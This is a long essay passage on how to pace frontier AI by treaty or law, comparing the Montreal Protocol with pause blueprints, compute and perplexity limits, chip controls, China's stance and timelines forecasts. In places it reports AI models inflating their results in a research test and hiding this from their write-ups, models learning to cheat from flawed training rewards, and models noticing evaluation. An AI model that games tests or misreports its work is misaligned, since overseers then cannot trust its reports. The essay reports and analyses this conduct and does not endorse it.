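Several writers on AI treat the Protocol as a precedent. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single international body do the most advanced AI research, with a moratorium on unauthorized models everywhere else. It cites the Protocol as an example of global cooperation and praises the move from CFCs to "safer HFC technology". HFCs were safer for the ozone layer, but by 2023 governments had spent seven years trying to get rid of them. A proposal to channel all advanced AI into one institution should also consider that the Protocol's replacement for CFCs later had to be replaced.

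*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses framework conventions, which are broad treaties that leave the detailed duties to later protocols. The ozone treaties worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two and a half years later. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, but a treaty of this kind commits its parties to little until a protocol adds detailed duties.

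*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the most careful comparison between the Protocol and AI. It attributes the Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement about the risk, available alternatives, and money and technology for the countries that would otherwise lose out. It warns that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and creates sharper competition.

Its first condition is a little too strict. Governments signed the Protocol in 1987, before scientists had explained the ozone hole, and agreement on the science grew as the treaty expanded. Its point about varied actors applies more to companies that use AI than to frontier developers. There are about as few frontier developers as there were big CFC producers, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips.

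The lack of alternatives is a more serious difficulty. DuPont could support a ban because it had something else to sell to the same customers. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but nobody has an equally useful and clearly safer substitute for a more capable model. If one existed, its developer might well campaign for a law against the less safe models.

Violations of an AI treaty would also be harder to detect. Montzka's team could find illegal production from air samples taken thousands of miles away, but an inspector looking for a secret training run would need access to data centers, or at least good information about chips and electricity.

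Under NOAA's timetable for the 2026 ozone assessment, authors submitted their second drafts in January, outside experts reviewed them in the spring, and the finished report is due on December 31. That pace works for chemicals that stay in the air for half a century, but a panel on AI would have to work much faster.

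## Proposals to limit every frontier developer at once

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause because it didn't want to stop while its rivals carried on. By then, several groups had drafted plans to stop everyone together. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, explains the reasoning in the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* He thinks a race to AGI can end in only four ways: the racers stop, by agreement or because somebody forces them to; one of them wins and stops the rest; they destroy each other's capacity to race; or several of them build superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre finds only the first acceptable, and argues that no racer can stop while the others keep going.

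Years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised a similar idea, an agreed limit on how much AI capability could grow each year, but no such agreement followed. The company also wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to audit the largest projects.

### Three blueprints

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment. In the second, international institutions would keep rivalry between countries from ending the halt. People would build much more powerful AI only in the third phase, once they understood how to control it. ControlAI has since drafted bills for Britain and the United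 States, according to its *The Direct Institutional Plan*.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) relies more on counting computation. It would cap the total computation that goes into a model at 10^27 operations and limit an AI system's running speed to 10^20 operations per second. The United States would start by asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the 10^27 cap, and could lift this pause if other countries didn't take similar steps. Within about a year, it would require developers to register training runs above 10^25 operations. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips.

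The strictest of the three plans is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

| | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI's draft treaty |
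|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Bans on superintelligence and on abilities that could lead to it | 10^27 operations in total, and 10^20 per second when running | 10^24 operations for training, and 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Who runs it | National regulators, then international institutions, with one body doing all frontier research | National regulators, then an international agency | A coalition led by the United States and China |
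| How long it lasts | 20 years for the first phase | Until the agency judges it safe to raise the cap | Until AI development can proceed without risking catastrophe |

Aguirre set his cap above the size of any model that existed in March 2025. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Aguirre's count also includes work such as preparing the data, but his cap would probably still have allowed most of these models. MIRI's limit would have stopped even DeepSeek's V3, which used about three times the operations that limit allows.

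Like the EU's threshold, any fixed cap weakens as training methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the same were true of language models, a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10^27 operations to about 6 × 10^25 after three years to hold abilities constant. After the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*, the cap would be around 10^19. A single H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can perform that many operations in about three hours.

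Progress probably wouldn't continue at that pace for 20 years, especially if governments restricted research. MIRI's treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. But a research ban is much harder to police than a ban on large training runs, because a few people can work out a better training method with a modest number of chips.

Aguirre's cap is more politically acceptable, and he acknowledges that it may need to be lowered. The international agency he proposes could do that without a new treaty, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts. The agency could also raise the cap, and developers with expensive models waiting would lobby for that.

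### How inspectors would check the limits

Advanced AI depends on unusually few suppliers. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Governments could therefore register each chip when it leaves the factory and record every later sale. The registry would miss chips that companies bought before it opened or obtained through smugglers. It would also show only who has the chips, not how they use them.

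Inspectors could visit data centers to check compliance. MIRI's treaty would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility. That threshold is very low for an industry that buys chips by the hundred thousand. But 16 H100s would take about two years at perfect efficiency to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so a hidden cluster would have to be a good deal larger to break it quickly. Such a cluster might still be hard to find, because 16 H100s use only about as much power as two or three home car chargers.

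Inspectors at a registered data center would still need to determine whether it is training a model or serving customers, because the same chips do both. A growing part of training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and is adjusted to favor the behavior that earned a reward. The model spends much of this time generating answers, as it does for customers, so training and serving customers can look alike from outside.

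Under Aguirre's plan, companies would at first send regulators good-faith estimates of their computation every quarter. Later, the chips would produce signed records that are hard to forge. His accounting rules would prevent some obvious ways of evading the cap. If a developer trained a large model with 9 × 10^26 operations and then used another 2 × 10^26 to train a small one on its answers, the small model would count as 1.1 × 10^27 and exceed the cap. But at least until the signed records exist, this works only if the developer discloses where the answers came from.

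Aguirre would also build controls into the chips. A chip could be set to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop after a set amount of work until a "governor" renewed its permission. Signed messages could also verify its rough location. If a chip returns one within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. These controls would reduce the need for inspectors to see a company's models or data. They would do little about older chips that lack them, and a government with good engineers might learn to disable the controls.

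### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Altman and Brockman returned to the idea of joint limits on November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly smarter than them. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

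As a yardstick, they suggest perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model reads text in tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives higher probabilities to the right tokens, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which here is about 1.39.

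Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and Pachocki doesn't know which to expect at 0.68 to 0.70, though he thinks they could be transformative.

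Pachocki argues for using perplexity to set a limit because tests for dangerous abilities cover only the ones somebody has thought of, while perplexity may show that a model has become more capable in general. He wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could cause a sudden burst of improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027, and he expects safety research to be too slow to keep up.

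The proposal leaves out most of what would make it bind developers. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. If the developers set the limit at a level that none of them expected to reach for two years, they could all sign and carry on as before.

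Comparing developers would also be difficult. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which outsiders can't see. Even on the same text, the result depends on how a model splits words into tokens. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4 and has a perplexity of 4. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this, but developers would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

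### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on pretraining loss.

The most basic is that it doesn't count what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures:

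| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's level could therefore have applied for most of that time without slowing OpenAI much.

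Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat easily. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looked worse without making the model less capable, and they would lose almost nothing by doing so, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Developers would then want their models to look worse than they are, whereas on most safety tests companies want high scores and train for them.

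Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. If a badly designed training exercise rewards a model for cheating, the model may learn to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of training exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In its automated tests, its models with more pretraining showed less misaligned behavior than its smaller ones, though Kaplan warns that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

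Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and he wanted to combine it with other measurements. So Kaplan's objections count most against using perplexity alone, which OpenAI didn't propose. But they show that the combination would have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

### Limits that redirect effort

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and spends 70 on pretraining and 30 on reinforcement learning. Each unit of pretraining adds 1 point of ability and each unit of reinforcement learning adds 0.8, for a total of 94. If a new rule limits pretraining to 20 units, the developer can move the other 50 to reinforcement learning and still gain 84 points. The rule cuts pretraining by more than 70% but slows progress by only about 11%, and the developer does over two and a half times as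 much reinforcement learning, which is the riskier kind of training. Progress would slow more if additional reinforcement learning brought diminishing returns.

By the counterfactual test, such a rule does bind the developer, because the developer has changed its plans and lost some progress. The rule fails because its drafters lacked foresight. The Montreal Protocol also redirected an industry, from CFCs to HFCs, but HFCs at least solved the problem the treaty addressed, ozone depletion.

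Developers could also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* when summarizing Anthropic's reply. They could then apply all of those methods at once when the limit rose. A two-year halt might therefore end with a jump that was harder to manage than two years of steady progress.

A cap on computation, by contrast, misses gains in efficiency, which perplexity captures if they improve pretraining. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity for this reason. But a computation cap can cover later stages of training. Aguirre's total includes reinforcement learning, and MIRI's treaty limits further training separately, so a developer couldn't escape the limits by moving work from one stage to another. Using both measures would close more of the gaps, but regulators would have to measure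 two things that developers have reasons to misreport.

Kaplan would add direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei, his chief executive, wants a law covering all frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an agency would set capability thresholds and block models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. The SAFE AI Act would go further by allowing direct limits on how fast capabilities grow.

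Capability thresholds are the limits most closely tied to the dangers people fear. But Anthropic abandoned its general promise to pause partly because it had trouble measuring whether a model had crossed one, and Amodei hasn't proposed any specific thresholds. An agency would face the same ambiguous test results, though it would have no commercial interest in how they were interpreted.

### Whether China would join

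Chinese developers are close enough behind the leaders that a long halt would need China's agreement. There were some encouraging signs in November 2026. China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

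None of this commits China to a joint limit. A country can regulate its own companies without letting foreign inspectors into its data centers, and an essay in a party journal is not an offer to negotiate. But leaders who believe AI could escape control have their own reason to want limits, which would make an agreement easier to reach and keep.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. He welcomes the two governments' steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. China may find these terms unattractive, since it would be accepting limits from a country still trying to hold it back. Aguirre would instead apply chip restrictions to countries that stay outside the agreement. Joining would then give a country something it wanted, as it did under the Montreal Protocol.

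The United States may also have some room to slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models' answers, published research and stolen secrets, and can copy methods that others have already paid to test. Chinese developers would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

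Suppose American developers are six months ahead and begin to work at half speed. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would catch up in a year. If half of China's speed depended on following the Americans, Chinese developers would slow to three quarters of their old speed and need two years to catch up. If all of it did, both countries would move at half speed and the gap would stay the same. China's dependence is probably somewhere between these extremes, and ChinaTalk predicts that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead. That China would probably slow down too is a good reply to people who reject any slowdown because of China. It does little to support a 20-year halt, which would give Chinese developers plenty of time to catch up on their own.

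### Enforcement, power and lost benefits

Even a short slowdown is difficult for outsiders to check. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The post accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company's filing for investors also mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Competitors deciding whether to slow down themselves would want better evidence. Embedded evaluators could provide it within one country, but an international agreement would need something closer to Aguirre's chip controls.

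An agreement must also deal with a country that breaks it openly. Export controls can deny that country new chips, but they can't remove the ones it already has. If it also has nuclear weapons, other countries may not dare to do much more. Supporters can reply that a treaty only needs to deter most countries from breaking it and make violations visible enough that the others find out in time.

Some critics distrust the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit agreed by today's leading developers could protect their position, especially if they also chose how to measure the limit. This objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's agreement between laboratories than to Amodei's proposed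 law, although companies influence laws too.

Under government control, whoever grants permission for chips to run could use that power against a political opponent or a rival country. Aguirre admits that his plan would look a lot like nationalizing computation, but he considers that safer than nationalizing the most powerful AI systems. He suggests dividing the power so that, for example, any three of five governors could renew a chip's permission and no single one could shut it down. *A Narrow Path* would be harder to protect this way because it puts all frontier research in one institution. Its supporters can fairly answer that an unrestricted race would also concentrate power, perhaps in a single company.

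A halt would also delay medical treatments and other benefits, and some people would die waiting for them. Aguirre acknowledges this harm but thinks specialized AI tools could provide most of the benefits. For example, he says AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. His argument has weakened since he made it in early 2025, because the mathematical breakthroughs Pachocki describes came from a general-purpose model.

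Aguirre's better argument is that people who wait can still build a powerful system later, but may not be able to undo a disaster caused by rushing. How long they should wait depends on how likely the disaster is and how much safer the delay would make them. A halt would do little good, despite having all the drawbacks of a delay, if it only gave developers time to prepare a bigger jump in capabilities.

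Other critics think limits on pace are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban would avoid arguments about when to raise a limit, but enforcing it would still require recognizing a forbidden system before anyone finished building it.

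## How AI development differs from other systems people have tried to plan

Any joint limit on frontier AI would apply to a handful of companies. That is the clearest difference between AI development and the economies and cities that the critics of planning had in mind.

### A small and visible industry

Hayek's central planner needed facts from millions of people, most of them unknown to the planner. Only five frontier developers signed the September 2026 accord in Washington, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. Even with the leading Chinese laboratories included, a regulator could know every frontier developer by name. The supply chain is even more concentrated. It depends on ASML and TSMC, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with the most advanced chips.

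Large training runs are also hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 29,000 H100 chips to finish in 100 days. This assumes each chip averages 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. With cooling, the chips would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but a site like this still needs a large grid connection and shows up in satellite photographs.

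Developers can also reverse some decisions more easily than a city can remove a freeway, which is Rittel and Webber's example of a decision that is hard to undo. Most people use frontier models over the internet, so a developer can change or withdraw a model for everybody at once, as Anthropic did in June when the US government forced it to suspend its best models.

Outsiders can find out how fast a developer is moving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Soviet planners, by contrast, relied on reports from thousands of factories whose managers had reasons to lie.

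But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work. A regulator who tracked only chips and training runs could have missed it. Hayek warned about this sort of mistake when he criticized economists for valuing whatever they could measure.

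### Where the planners' problems return

A general-purpose model does whatever its users can get it to do, and its developer learns what that is partly by trying it, whereas a refrigerant factory makes the product it was built to make. Kolt and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had much the same structure as earlier models but was larger, and turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples. They compare such jumps in ability to water freezing at a certain temperature. Faults can also spread in surprising ways. Models that write insecure code tend to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects too, whereas a city planner can usually assume that a badly designed freeway won't harm the water supply.

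The industry is also concentrated only at the stage of making models. Someone who stole DuPont's recipe for a refrigerant would still have needed a chemical plant, but a model's weights are the finished product, and a thief may need only a few servers to run them. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can get them legally. The best open models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. A safeguard that controls who can use a closed model may therefore delay misuse of a dangerous ability by only those few months, unless the developers of open models hold back too.

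Hayek's knowledge problem takes a different form in AI, where the important facts are in a few offices but the people there don't want to release them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. His second reason is a problem for anyone who thinks transparency is the answer, because publishing the cause of the speedup could speed up the race. Publishing the price of tin, in Hayek's example, helps people adjust to a shortage.

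METR reported that, even with full access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain. The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so a regulator who examined only products on sale would have missed them. Three of these models had finished training between July and October. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, had predicted that companies would automate AI research almost entirely out of public view.

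Developers would find it painful to give up this automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, describes a survey of the company's researchers about what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Investors add to the pressure, because people who buy shares in an AI company generally expect it to grow, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was at work.

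Governments and suppliers have their own reasons to want AI development to continue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump both disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Concentration in the chip industry therefore has both benefits and drawbacks, since the company best placed to help governments track chips makes its money by selling more of them.

Rivalry between states can make waiting dangerous. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, wants developers to pause work on better training methods until security and alignment catch up. But in an interview summarized in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he worries that if a developer built a very powerful model and held it back for safety, there would be a good chance that somebody would steal the model or the techniques behind it. A city that postpones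 a freeway doesn't face this risk. So a plan to pause has to include improving security early, preferably before developers have anything worth stealing.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2040

Regulators also don't know how long they have. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. At the end of that year, the group moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

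Five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

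METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI's contribution alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then projected the new figures forward in several ways.

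| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's older model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

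These results are fairly close together, but the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Some of the data are also self-reported. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and people may be poor judges of this. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier.

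Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He mainly disagrees with the AI Futures Project about whether AI researchers could keep finding large improvements with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data.

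Naam makes a similar case in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, estimating that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose, as a simplification, that each unit of progress helps AI produce r more units, which produce r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total comes to 1/(1 − r). If the loop is five times too weak, r is 0.2 and self-improvement raises total progress by only 25%. The 1.7 figure is compatible with this, because models can speed up research a great deal even if most of their own ability comes from bigger computers. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

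Erdil's forecast seems to have moved as well. In a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why it would take another 30 years to automate remote work fully. If Erdil meant roughly the same thing by full automation both times, his forecast date has moved about 15 years earlier.

### A test of automated research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can do a whole research project without human help. Epoch asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialized chip and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent method, invented by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper.

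On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better, and they recognized in their records that this would inflate the scores. Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 barely did.

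Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the published method without acknowledging it, but it still fell short. This suggests that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck too. In another study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on two unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

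Models do much better when they can check their own success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception, each of which already had standard tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but their success rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

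Epoch's result is compatible with METR's, because AI can double the pace of research while people still choose the projects and catch the mistakes. But Epoch compared the models with only one human method, and developers have stronger unreleased models. The test is therefore better evidence that research wasn't fully automated by mid-2026 than that it won't be in 2027.

### Twenty years, or the first one

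Suppose a 20-year plan, like the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, begins in January 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right and nobody slows down, some company will have to decide that year whether to let AI design its successors. Reviews every four years, as in the Montreal Protocol, would not start until 2031. The SAFE AI Act's ordinary powers would also come too late, in July 2028 at the earliest. The rules, security and oversight already in place in 2027 would therefore matter most, and the plan's arrangements for the 2030s might never matter.

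If full automation comes in 2040, the same plan will have been reviewed in 2031, 2035 and 2039. Governments could build an inspectorate and correct their early mistakes, much as they did with the ozone treaty. The main danger would then be that people lose patience. Strict rules rushed through in 2027 might look absurd by 2032, and developers would have years to lobby against them.

Epoch's test doesn't point to either date, but a plan could use a similar test to decide when to tighten limits. It could tighten them when models match, say, half of the gain from a recent human invention, rather than in a particular year. Someone would have to keep finding inventions that the models hadn't seen, as Epoch's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows. The inflated write-ups also matter for plans like OpenAI's Superalignment, which relied on an automated researcher to do much of the safety work. If people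 must check all of its output, the automated researcher will save less time than the plan assumes.

Dates are a poor foundation for a plan when one group's forecast can move by several years between August and November. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and is working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. That seems right, and it favors measures that are useful on either schedule, such as better security, outside evaluators and a legal power to halt a dangerous project.

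These are still urgent under Erdil's longer forecast. Few people would leave a house uninsured if it had a one in five chance of burning down within about two years. A long pause is a much greater sacrifice than buying insurance, though, and Erdil thinks it is too early for one. Patel reports that Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, agree that the world needs a workable plan in either case. They also agree that if making superintelligence go well requires a treaty, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

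A plan that works will also make the early forecast look wrong, because the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. If governments slow development and nothing dramatic happens in 2027, opponents will call the forecast a false alarm. Nobody can rerun the year without the plan to check, just as nobody can rerun events in Rittel and Webber's city without the extra police.

### Whether AI could plan better than people

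If planning fails because people can't gather and process enough information, AI might also help with the planning itself, since it can process far more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts this in a working paper summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*. He draws on a 1964 essay in which Hayek argued that people can neither predict events in a sufficiently complex system nor fully explain them afterwards. Sunstein argues that AI would face the same difficulty because the necessary data are practically impossible to collect.

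Sunstein's main evidence is a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. They had years of detailed data, yet their models did only slightly better than chance. The contest predates modern language models, so it doesn't show what AI can do now. But when so many teams fail with the same data, the data are probably at least part of the problem. Sunstein's other example is romance. Whether two people fall in love may depend on their childhoods or that morning's weather, and on how each reacts to the other.

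Sunstein concedes that AI can sometimes forecast better than people and may, given rich enough data, estimate an accurate range of probabilities. The strongest reply is that a planner often needs only a range. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if a model turned out to be dangerous. It is worth adopting whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. If human experts can say only that the chance is between 1% and 30%, they can't tell whether to adopt it. If AI can reliably narrow the range to between 10% and 30%, they should adopt it, even though they still don't know whether this particular model is dangerous.

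AI could also ease Hayek's original problem. Central planners rely on statistics that lose local detail because no person can read a million separate reports, but AI can read them all. It might also help with secrecy by examining a developer's confidential records and telling a regulator only whether the developer had broken a rule. And a planner for frontier AI has to anticipate the actions of perhaps a dozen companies and a few governments, which is a much smaller task than predicting the private lives of a whole population.

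Events of the last few months should temper this optimism. The AI Futures Project was forecasting progress in a small industry with unusually good data, yet its August models gave a low probability to what METR found in November. More computing power might have helped less than access to Anthropic's records. Sunstein makes a similar point about missing data. Regulated companies would also have AI, and could use it to find ways around a rule as quickly as the regulator could improve the rule.

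A regulator also cannot simply trust an AI reviewer, because the models in Epoch's test misled readers about their own results. Most of the models best suited to reviewing come from the companies that would be inspected. If an AI reviewer's finding could stop a release, the company that trained the reviewer might gain some control over its competitors.
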